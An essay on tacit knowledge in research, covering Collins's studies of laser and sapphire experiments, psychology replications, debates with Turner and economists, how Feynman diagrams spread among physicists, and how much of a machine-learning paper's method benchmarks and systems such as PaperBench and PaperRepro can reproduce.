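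The proposal would add only a few sentences to a paper. A course could adopt it just as easily, by stating how long earlier students took over an exercise and how many abandoned their first approach. Collins admits that under present conventions it would look like weakness, because scientists write as though the work had been effortless. He offers no evidence that such reports would help. Readers would learn how long to persist but not what to change, and a laboratory with less experience than the original might need far more than 165 runs. Still, the belief in Glasgow that a morning was enough seems to have done as much harm as the piano wire.

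### How a craft becomes routine

Procedures that only a few people can manage often become ordinary, and Collins describes four ways this happens. Experimenters who meet and watch each other notice what had been concealed, mismatched or impossible to convey on paper. As scientists understand an experiment better, they discover which of their habits matter and can then describe them to people they have never met, as happened with the transformer in the TEA laser. People who move between laboratories may spread a skill through a whole field while it is still tacit. Finally, someone may build a "turnkey" version of the apparatus, which works without the skill. The measurement of Q was heading this way when Collins wrote.

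Biologists have had the same problem. In a 2014 *Cell Reports* paper, Hines and colleagues described two laboratories that could not match each other's cell-sorting results until their members worked side by side. As in Glasgow, the people who needed the missing detail did not know what to ask for, and they found it by watching each other work.

A larger study suggests that researchers can add missing details to a written protocol once they find what makes results differ. LINCS's *Publication Summary* describes an attempt by five research centres to measure how sensitive cells are to drugs. One centre wrote the protocol, checked that it could reproduce its own results on different days, and sent the others the same cells, growth media and drugs. The first measurements still differed by up to 200-fold between centres. The researchers traced the sources of the variation and improved both the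 experimental procedure and the analysis. Two years after the study began, technical staff new to the protocol could match the earlier results after training. The researchers seem to have made unrecognized knowledge explicit, but the new staff had trainers as well as an improved protocol, and the summary does not separate the effects of the two.

Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, wrote that other laboratories had always managed to repeat her group's results, given time and careful attention to the conditions. She worried that a push to check findings would unfairly damage the reputations of careful scientists. The sapphire case supports her to some extent, since a less patient group would have reported that the Moscow figures could not be confirmed. But unless somebody specifies how much time is enough, her argument can be used to defend false results as well as true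 ones. A second-order measure of skill would give critics and defenders a number to debate.

### When psychologists repeat one another's studies

A physicist who measures a high Q knows that her technique is good. Researchers in many other fields have no such signal. They need to know the right result to tell whether an experiment was done properly, but they need a properly done experiment to find the right result. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Psychologists face it often, and they have made more effort to repeat one another's work since the early 2010s, when many well-known findings failed to replicate.

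Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed sixteen replication studies with Dutch public funding, nearly all in psychology or close to it. They interviewed all sixteen lead researchers and about twenty others, observed six experiments in progress and collected about 200 documents. They wanted to see whether Collins's observations from the 1970s and 1980s still held. They compared his "algorithmic model", in which a replicator follows instructions like a recipe, with his "enculturational model", in which she learns what matters by becoming part of a research culture.

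Many of the replicators began with the first model. One, called Susan in the study, expected to do everything "by the letter", and another thought she would only have to move the original computer programme to a newer version. Then they found the instructions vague. Susan said that she read something different each time she went through them. A researcher called Celine praised the original paper for its detail, but said that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors.

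The replicators in turn tried to write down everything for later researchers, and put their protocols, data and code online. This helped less than they had hoped. A laboratory manager on several multi-laboratory projects told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that he still had to contact the people who wrote the protocols, and that one study needed a video meeting to go through the text. Another researcher asked her students to replicate her own earlier studies, and they usually could not.

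Most of these gaps could each have been filled with one more sentence. The original authors answered questions in writing or on a call, so they could put the answers into words once they knew the questions. Because of this mismatched salience, even conscientious authors write incomplete methods, since they don't know what their readers will need to ask.

Experimenters' training was harder to write down. In one study, a research assistant had to be "strict and cold" so that participants would feel stressed. She learned this by copying her supervisor, Susan, and practising. Susan also had trainees go through the experiment as participants so that they knew how it felt. In another study, a researcher watched videos of the original experiment and tried to copy the calm manner she saw. In a third, a researcher told her assistant to practise using the eye tracker on a roommate until she got a feeling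 for it, and gave her three telephone numbers to call if something went wrong.

Brenninkmeijer and colleagues take these scenes as support for Collins. The scenes show how the psychologists learned, but not that an assistant who had only read the protocol would have produced different data. The team also chose the article's passages partly by looking for Collins's themes, including tacit knowledge, so the study is better evidence that such learning happens than of how much depends on it.

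The psychologists dealt with the experimenters' regress by settling as much as they could before they had any data. They pre-registered their studies, which means they published the procedure, the analysis and the criteria for success in advance. In one project, the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted. The team argued over whether 75% or 50% should count as a successful replication, and chose 75% partly because reviewers might find 50% too lenient. In another, the results met the team's criteria in most laboratories but not all. Some members then decided that the criteria had been too strict, and the team argued for a long time about how to word its conclusion.

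Agreeing on the criteria did not help the researchers work out why a replication had failed. Celine said a failure could always mean either that the team had not done exactly what the original researchers did or that the original effect had been due to chance. Another researcher could not reproduce an effect in the laboratory but remained sure that it existed. The Glasgow group was in a similar position in early 1999, except that it had an instrument that would eventually show whether its technique had improved.

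Several of the psychologists told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that doing a replication had changed how they worked. They questioned their own decisions about whom to exclude from a study and noticed how much information was missing from other people's papers. One, Nadia, said she could no longer read an article without seeing the gaps. Her colleagues wondered why she was being so difficult, and she thought this was because they had not done a replication yet.

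## Is any knowledge impossible to write down in principle?

The Dutch psychologists could usually fill a gap in a protocol with one more sentence once somebody had asked the right question. Perhaps a patient enough author could keep adding sentences until nothing was missing. Philosophers, sociologists and economists disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "writing knowledge down". For example, a description may let an engineer build a machine that performs a task but be useless to a person who wants to learn the task.

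### Rules for using rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy offers one argument for thinking that the author would never finish writing. He imagined a pupil who has learned to write out a series by adding two. The pupil gets everything right up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. He has understood "add two" to mean what others would call "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on", and every example he has seen fits that rule too. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil may misread that explanation as well. This regress concerns how anyone knows what a rule requires in a new case, whereas Ryle's concerned whether people consult a rule before they act.

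Collins applied the argument to school algebra in *The TEA Set*. Someone who can solve equations knows that $x$ means the same in chalk as in print, whatever the day of the week or the air temperature. She also knows that the $x$ in $x=5y$ is the same number as the $x$ in $5y=x$, but not the same as the $x$ in $x=5z$ unless $y=z$. In another sense, she uses the letter in the same way in all three equations. Anyone who tried to write down all these rules would end up with something like a list of every use of $x$ so far, which would not tell a pupil what to do next time. Collins remarked that it makes sense to say "Mr Jones taught me to solve equations in the third week of January 1947", but not to say that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week.

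This shows that no text can give its readers everything they need to understand it, but it is weaker evidence that any particular piece of knowledge cannot be written down. Each of Collins's remarks about $x$ is itself a written rule that a teacher could give to a pupil who needed it. Nobody can write a list that excludes every possible misunderstanding, but an author only has to deal with the ones her readers have, and nearly everyone who opens a textbook on neural networks can already use $x$. Wittgenstein thought there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show by following the rule in practice. He did not conclude that competent people carry further hidden rules.

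Collins could answer that scientists cannot always rely on a common background. He thinks research communities differ in what their members consider legitimate to do with a symbol, a word or a piece of apparatus. He quotes Peter Winch's example of a biochemist who discovers a new germ. If doctors already accept the germ theory of disease, her discovery adds a fact to what they know, and a short report would probably be enough to convey it. A short report would probably not have been enough to introduce the idea of a germ into medicine, because that required changing how doctors diagnosed patients and what questions they asked about illness.

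The regress therefore matters most to people who change fields. A philosopher who takes up alignment research may know exactly what "belief" means in philosophy without knowing what her new colleagues would accept as evidence that a language model believes something.

### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

Collins returned to the question in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he admits that all his earlier writing had confused three different things.

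*Relational tacit knowledge*, which includes secrets and cases of mismatched salience, is tacit "for no deep reason". People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time. Until they do, learners can get it only through contact with someone who has it, so it feels to them just like the deeper kinds. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders passed on was relational, which is a large concession because the laser is his best-known case.

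*Somatic tacit knowledge* depends on what human bodies and brains can do. Collins pointed out in 2010 that a robot with much faster reactions than a human cyclist might balance by using Polanyi's formula. He also mentioned cycling on the Moon. The time a bicycle takes to topple is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g}$, so it would take about two and a half times as long there, giving the rider more time to think. Collins sees nothing mysterious about skills of this kind. The course notes *Collins* reproduce a passage in which he compares them to his cat's ability to hunt without knowing any rules about hunting.

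*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by living in that community. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes Collins's main example, natural language, which changes constantly and which no individual speaker controls. He says that individuals can only "borrow" it. He thinks Polanyi missed that cyclists need collective knowledge to ride in traffic, as well as somatic knowledge to balance. A robot that balanced perfectly would still have to learn local conventions, such as whether a driver who flashes his headlights means "go ahead" or "keep out of my way", which may differ between countries.

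Most skills combine the three. Collins argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The laser's electrodes also lacked a stated tolerance, but that tolerance depended on the physical discharge, so one experiment could find it and one sentence could record it. The tolerance for bread depends on what people will accept, which can change.

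The five kinds of knowledge that Collins described in the sapphire study fit the new scheme fairly well. Ostensive and unrecognized knowledge seem to be relational, like the first two kinds, since an expert can demonstrate ostensive knowledge and scientists may later discover unrecognized knowledge. Uncognized knowledge has to be divided into a bodily kind, such as balance, and a communal kind, such as grammar. In 2001 Collins left open a dispute about uncognized knowledge. Reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain all human abilities one day, while their opponents hold that language is irreducibly social. In 2010 he accepted the reductionist view of bodily knowledge but not of communal knowledge.

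Even so, he leaves open the possibility that collective knowledge could in principle be written down. He says that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge will not be enough, but he allows that some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

Language models complicate Collins's main example. They became fluent largely by training on text, without living among speakers in any ordinary sense. Nobody had to write out the rules of usage for them, because the text contained so many examples. Collins could reply that the models depend on the people who wrote the text and will become outdated as usage changes. But a large body of writing can evidently pass on some collective knowledge by example, even when no one can state it.

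### Explicit for whom?

Collins recognises four ways of making something explicit: saying more about it, transforming it into another form, building a machine to do it, and explaining it scientifically. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), objects that the last two concern the task, not what a person knows about it. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they learned for finding the keys. Collins attributes this to human bodies, not to the nature of the knowledge, because a machine could type quickly by following rules. Thornton finds it strange that a machine built elsewhere should make a typist's own knowledge less tacit.

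For teaching, Thornton seems to be right. If explicit knowledge is knowledge in a form the reader can use, then Polanyi's formula makes balancing explicit for a robot's designer but not for a child learning to ride a bicycle.

Thornton also questions whether everything Collins calls tacit knowledge is knowledge. Collins later wrote that early laser builders did not necessarily know that the inductance of the top lead, one of the connecting wires, was important. They made it short, and got a working laser, by copying lasers with short leads. Thornton replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, so its length was just a feature that survived the copying. If Thornton is right, a newcomer can gain something useful from an expert who does not know it even tacitly, and can pick up useless or harmful habits in the same way.

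Other critics have focused on relational tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013) examines it in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* because he thinks its ambiguities deserve attention. A trade secret, for instance, is explicit to the people who keep it. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) proposes renaming the category and recommends that anyone who calls knowledge tacit specify for whom and when. It also raises the possibility of tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual, which has no obvious place among Collins's three kinds. Some research taste may be like this. When an experienced researcher feels that an experiment is not worth running, the feeling is not physical, and her colleagues may not share it. She may also be unable to explain it, even if she is willing to.

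### The codebook nobody opens

Many economists came to use "tacit" for almost any know-how that firms did not write down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that much supposedly tacit knowledge rests on a codebook, meaning a manual or an agreed set of terms and procedures, which the members of a group know so well that nobody consults it. A visitor sees them working without instructions and concludes that none exist. For example, everyone in an alignment team might follow conventions from a paper they all read three years ago, and a newcomer who has not heard of the paper could easily mistake this for intuition.

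On this view, whether people write knowledge down depends mainly on whether it is worth the effort. In the simplest version, a guide that takes $c$ hours to write and saves each of $n$ readers $b$ hours is worth writing if $nb>c$. A guide that takes 40 hours to write and saves each reader three needs fourteen readers to save more time than it took. A group with two newcomers a year would wait seven years for that, and by then the methods might have changed. The author also does the work, while other people get most of the benefit. So a group may have no guide even though someone could write one.

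The effort of writing things down explains a lot of what laboratories leave out. It poorly explains the missing sentence about the laser's electrodes, which would have taken almost no effort to write, but which the source laboratory did not know. The laser builders also had not absorbed and forgotten a codebook that mentioned inductance, because they were the first people to build such lasers and no such book existed.

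Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied to Cowan and colleagues in *Why All This Fuss About Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002). They argued that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character, and that most useful knowledge is a mixture of codified and tacit. They also denied that codification is always progress. Polanyi's learner driver illustrates their first point, because after ten years on the road he will know a good deal that was not in the manual he had memorised.

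The reply points to a limit on what codification can achieve, but it doesn't refute the claim about cost. Experts could still write down much more than they do, even if the result would never be complete. Someone deciding whether to write a guide mostly needs to know how much readers would gain from it, and neither side can settle that by analysing the concept of tacit knowledge.

### Does anything hidden have to pass between people?

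Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge. He set out his objection in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) and summarises it in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013). Social theorists often argue that people must share a framework of unstated assumptions because they could not communicate without one. Turner accepts that people may need something tacit to communicate or make discoveries, but he denies that it has to be the same thing in each person.

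Turner's main reason is that nobody has explained how exact copies could get from one head to another. Explicit communication is full of errors, even though people can repeat and check their words. A shared framework would have to pass between people far more accurately without anyone stating it, a process he calls "little short of magical".

He thinks individual habits can explain the same facts. A learner acts, gets feedback and adjusts until her performance is acceptable. Training can make people perform alike, but similar performance does not show that they have acquired the same thing inside. Wittgenstein's pupil and his teacher, for example, wrote identical numbers up to 1000. People who learn from uncontrolled experience are likely to differ even more, because nobody has designed the feedback to make them alike.

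Turner also discusses people who build practices around the same objects. American Indians became highly skilled riders after Europeans brought horses, but they perhaps owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship and may have learned most of what they needed by working with the horses. Researchers might learn from a shared piece of software in a similar way, if it responds clearly enough when they make a mistake.

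Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, directed the objection at Collins, arguing that Collins confuses the collective with the social. Collins's evidence about people who interact supports the claim that they learn from one another, but it does not show that they draw on something the group possesses beyond its members' habits.

Collins had already defended his view in general terms in 2011, when he answered his two reviewers. He compared the social to gravity as Newton understood it. Nobody could see or touch gravity, and Newton could not say how it acted at a distance, but it had consequences. In the same way, Collins uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain it. He says his account suits the "ontologically bashful". Turner's *Introduction* (2014) takes this to mean that Collins does not want to commit himself to a collective consciousness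 of the kind the sociologist Émile Durkheim described. However, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of Collins's book, describes a physical picture that Collins suggests, in which the brains of people in a society are connected much as neurones are connected within a single brain.

The comparison with gravity doesn't seem to answer Turner. Physicists accepted Newton's force because it predicted the motions of planets and tides, and no rival did this as well. But Turner offers a rival to Collins's explanation. Suppose someone returns after ten years abroad and uses a word that became offensive while she was away. Collins would say that the collective's language has changed, and Turner would say that the habits of the people around her have changed. Both would expect her to need contact with current speakers. The picture of connected brains is also compatible with Turner's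 view, because connected people can influence one another's habits without holding anything in common.

They may disagree more about what to expect from training. If students absorb a shared practice from a laboratory, they should tend to agree about new cases as well as familiar ones. If they only acquire similar habits, two students of the same mentor may agree on every case they discussed with her and disagree on the next. A mentor could test this by giving former students the same unfamiliar result and asking each separately what experiment to run next. Frequent disagreement would count against Collins's view, but agreement would not prove it, since similar habits can also carry over to new cases.

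### What a curriculum writer can use

The regress argument is a reason to stop trying to write a complete guide. An author can instead state what she assumes readers can already do, watch a few readers use a draft, and add sentences where they go wrong. Collins's relational category suggests this will uncover a good deal, because much of what readers lack is tacit only because nobody has noticed they lack it. Somatic limits probably matter much less to alignment researchers, who work mainly at a keyboard, than to someone clamping a silk thread.

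If Collins is right about collective knowledge, anyone writing a guide should expect trouble with changing standards, such as how many runs colleagues now want to see before they believe a result. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, add that scientists rely on collective knowledge to judge one another's skill and trustworthiness. A guide can describe such standards as of a given date, with examples of work that met them and work that did not, but its readers will still need some way to learn when the standards have changed.

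An author can learn from Cowan and colleagues to look for the old codebook, the written instructions an expert once learned from, before concluding that the expert works by intuition. She might ask what the expert read as a beginner, or have a recent learner write the first draft while he still remembers which instructions he needed. She should also consider how many people are likely to use the guide, since it may be worth writing for a whole field even if it isn't for one laboratory.

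Exercises are more promising if Turner is right that nothing hidden has to pass from mentor to student. A student could then acquire good habits from any feedback that corrects the right mistakes, though someone with the skill may have to design it. The curriculum writer should also test students on cases unlike those in the exercises, because two students who give the same correct answers may have learned different rules.

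## Does the problem arise in theory and code as well as at the bench?

Alignment researchers work mostly on arguments and software. They don't have to machine electrodes, and nearly everything they handle is text, such as a proof, a program or the log of a training run. A careful reader might therefore hope to learn the work by reading alone and avoid the laser builders' difficulties.

In 1974 Collins expected the problem to arise in theory too, though he did not test this. He wrote that all types of knowledge, "however pure", consist partly of tacit rules. He thought better methods of observation might let someone study theorists directly, but he did not know how to do it.

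The historian David Kaiser (2005) studied theorists by following one of their tools. *Drawing Theories Apart* traces how physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in the late 1940s. The book begins with a joke by the physicist George Gamow, who liked being a theorist because he could lie on a couch with his eyes closed and nobody could tell whether he was working. Kaiser thinks historians took this picture too seriously. He argues that since at least the mid-twentieth century, most theorists have spent their days calculating and have had to learn to use "paper tools" much as experimenters learn to use apparatus.

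### A shortcut that experts could not follow

Feynman designed his diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles and light affect one another. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They may exchange one photon, two or any number, and a physicist who wants to know how likely they are to scatter has to add up all the possibilities. Each extra photon brings in another factor of about 1/137, so the sum looks like this:

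$$A \approx a_1\left(\tfrac{1}{137}\right)+a_2\left(\tfrac{1}{137}\right)^2+a_3\left(\tfrac{1}{137}\right)^3+\dots$$

Here $a_n$ collects everything that can happen with $n$ photons, and the square of $A$ gives the probability. Because the factors shrink fast, the physicist should be able to stop after a term or two.

In practice, theorists could rarely get past the first term. The later terms came out infinite and were also very long. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser describes a student of Werner Heisenberg who tried the next term in the mid-1930s and got hundreds of pieces, some of which ran to four or five lines of algebra. It was easy to confuse two of them or leave one out.

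Feynman used drawings to keep track of the pieces. A straight line stands for a moving electron, a wavy line for a photon, and a point where they meet for an electron emitting or absorbing a photon. Each line and each meeting point corresponds to a factor in an integral. To work out the second term for two electrons, a physicist draws the nine ways they can exchange two photons, turns each drawing into its integral and adds the results. Feynman also showed how to alter the integrals, one at a time, to remove some of the infinities.

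Richard Feynman presented his diagrams to 28 theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. The talk went badly. It was rushed and followed a day-long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had solved the problem of the infinities without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and others kept interrupting, and some asked in exasperation what rules governed the drawings.

The confusion lasted for years, which is stronger evidence than one bad talk. Hans Bethe, a world expert on the subject who worked in the same department as Feynman, repeatedly asked him for coaching. So did Ted Welton, who had studied with Feynman as an undergraduate. Robert Marshak, who had been at the meeting, could not use the diagrams and had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. These men had plenty of contact with the one person who certainly had the skill, so contact with an expert was evidently not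 enough to learn it quickly.

Part of the trouble was that Feynman had not explained where his rules came from. *Book Review* (2021), an essay on Kaiser's book, quotes Feynman's 1949 article, in which he said he was publishing the results first because they were easier to understand than the derivation. His younger colleague Freeman Dyson had talked with him about the diagrams throughout the spring of 1948 and during a drive across the United States that summer. Dyson then derived the diagrams from mathematics that other physicists already accepted and wrote explicit rules for using them.

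### How the diagrams travelled

After Dyson published his rules in 1949, a competent theorist could in principle have learned the method in a library. *Tools without Theories*, Smeenk's review of Kaiser's book, reports Kaiser's finding that physicists instead became proficient almost exclusively through personal contact with people who already were. Most of the contacts led back to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Dyson coached a group of young researchers on short appointments. They moved on to jobs elsewhere and taught their new colleagues and students, in what Kaiser calls a "postdoc cascade".

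Dyson's rules did not end the difficulties. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged increasingly detailed letters because they kept getting different answers to what they thought was the same calculation. As late as 1953, Leonard Schiff of Stanford thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that his student understood the diagrams and had used them in his thesis.

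The three letter-writers complicate the case for contact, much as the laser builders' telephone calls did. They were trying to settle their differences by comparing their work in writing. A published article does not allow this, because a reader who goes wrong on the fourth line cannot send that line to the author and ask what happened. The advantage seems to have come at least partly from being able to ask.

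A story about Enrico Fermi shows that sharing an author's background may do little to help a reader understand a particular paper. In the summer of 1949, Fermi complained that he could not make sense of one of Bethe's recent papers, and so could not reproduce or extend its calculations. *Book Review* notes that both were experts in the field and had worked closely together during the war. Fermi was therefore as well placed as anyone to infer what Bethe had left unstated. The simplest explanation is that the paper omitted steps Bethe could have written down. If so, this is a case of ordinary omission in a field that uses no apparatus.

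The best comparison would be with a country that received the articles but few visitors. The Soviet Union came close, because the Cold War restricted contact with Western physicists. Kaiser's lists of articles that used Feynman diagrams begin in 1949 for the main American and Japanese journals and in 1952 for the leading Soviet journal. One would expect a delay like this if articles alone were a poor way to learn the method. However, Soviet theorists may have had other priorities, or political reasons to avoid an American technique.

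Japan is harder to explain, because articles with diagrams appeared there in the same year as in the United States, despite its distance from Princeton. Japanese theorists had a head start, since Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had independently found a way to remove the infinities. He later shared the Nobel Prize with Feynman and Schwinger for this work. Perhaps people who have already struggled with a problem can learn a new method for it from a text alone.

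*The power of a good idea* fits several epidemic models to records of the diagrams' spread in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. In the simplest such model, the number of new cases each month is proportional to $SI/N$, where $I$ of the $N$ people in a population have the disease and $S$ could still catch it. The fitted values reflected deliberate social organisation and the long life of an idea, which stays with people much longer than influenza does. This is consistent with Kaiser's account of coaching at Princeton, but a good fit would not prove that the diagrams spread through personal contact. Each new user also writes articles, so the amount of published material grows with $I$ as well, and a method that spread entirely through print could produce much the same curve.

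Kaiser's evidence has the same weakness as Collins's, because nobody assigned some theorists to read Dyson and others to visit him. A young physicist who badly wanted to learn the diagrams would have tried to get to Princeton, and a department that wanted them would have hired someone from there. The pattern shows that personal contact was the normal way to learn the diagrams and probably a much faster one, at least in the first five years.

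The difficulty did not last. By the mid-1960s, students could learn Feynman diagrams from several textbooks. Physicists in the early 1950s had earned doctorates for evaluating a few diagrams by hand, but when Kaiser wrote, a desktop computer could draw and evaluate a thousand simple ones in about five minutes. So theory has its own version of the turnkey apparatus, although most students who used the textbooks presumably had teachers too.

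### The same drawings in different hands

Feynman and Dyson disagreed about what the diagrams were. Dyson treated them as bookkeeping for an equation and always began with the equation. Feynman thought they showed particles interacting in space and time, and trusted them more than any derivation. The disagreement carried over into teaching. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell opened their textbooks of 1964 and 1965 by suggesting, as an extreme view, that the complete set of diagrams is the theory. Many other textbooks mixed methods that rested on different assumptions, because the rapidly growing number of students needed to calculate quickly.

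Research groups also used the diagrams for different purposes. Norman Kroll's circle used them to calculate small corrections in quantum electrodynamics, much as Dyson had intended. Marshak's group worked on mesons, particles involved in the force that holds atomic nuclei together. This force is so strong that the factor of 1/137 no longer applies, and later terms in the sum need not be smaller than earlier ones. Feynman warned Fermi, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Marshak and his colleagues still found the diagrams useful for sorting through the possible forms of the interaction, which did not require adding up a series.

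An instruction like Feynman's is easy to print in a textbook, but it covers only when one use of the tool will fail. Marshak's students could learn what else the tool might be good for from the work going on around them. The variety between groups is some evidence that students learned particular habits from particular teachers. It also supports Turner against Collins, because physicists worldwide used the same drawings successfully without sharing an understanding of what they meant.

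Kaiser connects this with Thomas Kuhn's idea of exemplars, the model problems that science students work through before attempting research. Kuhn thought that textbooks almost never contain adequate rules for solving such problems or for extending the solutions to new ones. This is a stronger argument for practice than for mentors, because an author who can't state the rule can still print thirty problems, and someone learning to construct proofs in alignment theory could work through them alone. She would have more trouble judging whether a method suits the problem at all, the question that separated Feynman from Marshak.

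Smeenk doubts that the diagrams were always as important as Kaiser claims. In the 1960s, Geoffrey Chew and his followers tried to build a theory of the nuclear force without the usual quantum fields. Kaiser treats their Feynman-like drawings as central to this effort, but Smeenk suspects that the real advance came from applying complex analysis, a branch of mathematics. If he is right, the drawings are an imperfect marker of the skill, because a physicist could draw them without having mastered the mathematics, or master it and seldom draw them.

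Smeenk proposes asking whether different people who use the diagrams reliably reach the same conclusions. This would be a good test of whether a paper tool has become routine, and the three letter-writers were failing it in 1950. But comparing answers can be a slow way to find a mistake, whereas a fault in a badly built laser shows up much sooner. Kroll and Robert Karplus published one of the first long calculations with diagrams, and eight years passed before other physicists found a series of algebraic errors in it. The errors changed only the fifth decimal place.

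### What a machine-learning paper leaves out

Code seems to be the opposite case. A program has to state every step precisely enough for a machine to carry it out, and anyone with the files can make a perfect copy in seconds. Collins studied the difficulty of reproducing a laser in another laboratory, which would mostly disappear if lasers could be copied like files.

However, most readers begin with a paper, and a paper describes only a small part of the program behind it. Authors have limited space and want to explain their new idea, so they leave out whatever they regard as standard. They also write for colleagues who already know the field and mostly want to understand the result. Some of the omitted choices strongly affect the results.

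The best-documented example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method OpenAI published in 2017 that developers later used to train language models on human preferences. The system being trained tries actions and receives rewards. PPO makes actions that went better than expected more likely, but limits how far any one update can change the system's behaviour. The original paper presented this limit as the main idea.

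OpenAI's program also did several other things, including rescaling the rewards. It kept a running total $R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t$, where $r_t$ is the latest reward and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one, and divided each reward by the standard deviation of these totals so far. It did this because part of the system learns to predict future rewards, and settings that work well when a typical reward is 1 may work badly when it is 1,000. But a reader who built PPO from the central idea alone would have no reason to include this step, and the program would still run without it.

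Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined nine such details in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They trained simulated walking robots with all sixteen on-off combinations of four of these details. They got the best scores only with the reward scaling, a gradually falling learning rate and a particular way of setting the network's starting values. Overall, the details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an earlier method. In 2022, Huang and colleagues published *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, compiled largely from OpenAI's public code and its revision history. Some of the 37 matter only for video games or simulated robots.

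These details were all in the public code, but readers could not tell from it which lines were important, just as people could not tell from a working laser that the inductance of its transformer was important. The researchers had to find out by experiment, which was much easier than it was for the laser builders because they could copy the program, change one thing and run it again, knowing that everything else was the same. They could then describe each detail in a sentence or two, and a beginner can now work through the list without help.

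PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, measured how much of this kind of work AI systems could do. They asked the systems to reproduce twenty recent machine-learning papers without the original code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which divided the work into 8,316 items. The best system scored 21.0%. People who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted three of the papers, and the best of three attempts on each averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It was ahead of the humans at first but fell behind after about a day.

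Those scores are for AI systems from early 2025, which are long out of date. The human score is more useful here. Even skilled people given a paper and two days reproduced less than half of what the markers were looking for. Lack of time must explain some of this, and the test can't show how much an hour with the authors would have helped.

### Recovering the omissions without asking the authors

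A later experiment tried to identify where the missing details can be found. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro that writes the code for a paper and fills in the gaps from other sources. They began by treating each reproduction as a set of decisions, such as which loss function to use or how to prepare the data. They then defined four levels of resources:

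- $\mathcal R_0$: the paper itself.
- $\mathcal R_1$: also the papers it cites, with their code.
- $\mathcal R_2$: also the error messages, logs and scores from attempts to run the new program.
- $\mathcal R_3$: also the papers, code and trial runs of the wider group of researchers who use similar methods.

A decision $\phi$ counts as tacit knowledge if a given agent cannot settle it from the paper but can settle it with everything in $\mathcal R_3$:

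$$\mathcal K=\{\phi : \mathcal R_0\nvdash\phi,\ \mathcal R_3\vdash\phi\}$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "is enough to determine". Li and colleagues use Collins's three names for the steps in between. They call a decision relational if the neighbouring code is enough to make it, somatic if the agent has to run the program, and collective if the agent needs the wider group's experience.

PaperRepro works through the same steps. Several language-model reviewers first rank the cited papers by how relevant their code is, and the system keeps the top few. It then decides what it can reuse from their programs, what it must adapt and what it must write from scratch. It repeatedly runs the result, reads the logs and makes repairs. It had already practised on 191 other papers, grouped by method, and recorded patterns that appeared in at least half of a group and improved results on a separate set of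 papers.

The test set was 40 papers from 2025 onwards, on recommendation systems, time series and data in the form of networks. Li and colleagues compared each generated program's score with the official program's. If the official program scores 0.80 and the generated one 0.72, the gap is 10%. A generated program that does not run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, against about 34.7% for AutoReproduce, the best rival system, which also looks up code from cited papers. All the systems used the language model Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap was smallest on long-term forecasting (3.3%) and largest on detecting anomalies in time series (25.4%).

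Li and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysis of neighbouring code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without lessons from the wider group | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selection of relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without feedback from trial runs | 49.6% | 52.3% |

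Removing the trial runs widened the gap the most, as expected, since few programs of any length work the first time. We also can't easily tell how much of the gap reflects missing knowledge about the method. A gap of 50% might mean that every program did half as well as it should have, or that half of them crashed because of a trivial mistake. Nor can the increases be shares of the missing knowledge, because for recommendation systems they add up to about 110 percentage points, more than the whole scale.

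The system was given the gap between its results and the published ones, and it kept making changes until they were close or it ran out of attempts. It might therefore have matched the published score without reproducing the method. Li and colleagues guarded against this by asking experts to rate how faithful and complete the code was. The experts gave PaperRepro an average of 8.5 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.2, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

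### Was the missing knowledge tacit?

Much of what PaperRepro recovered was already explicit, though not in the paper being reproduced. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of the code in its first drafts came from the published programs of neighbouring papers, either directly or with changes. The reader's problem was knowing which program to look in, and this fits Collins's relational category well enough.

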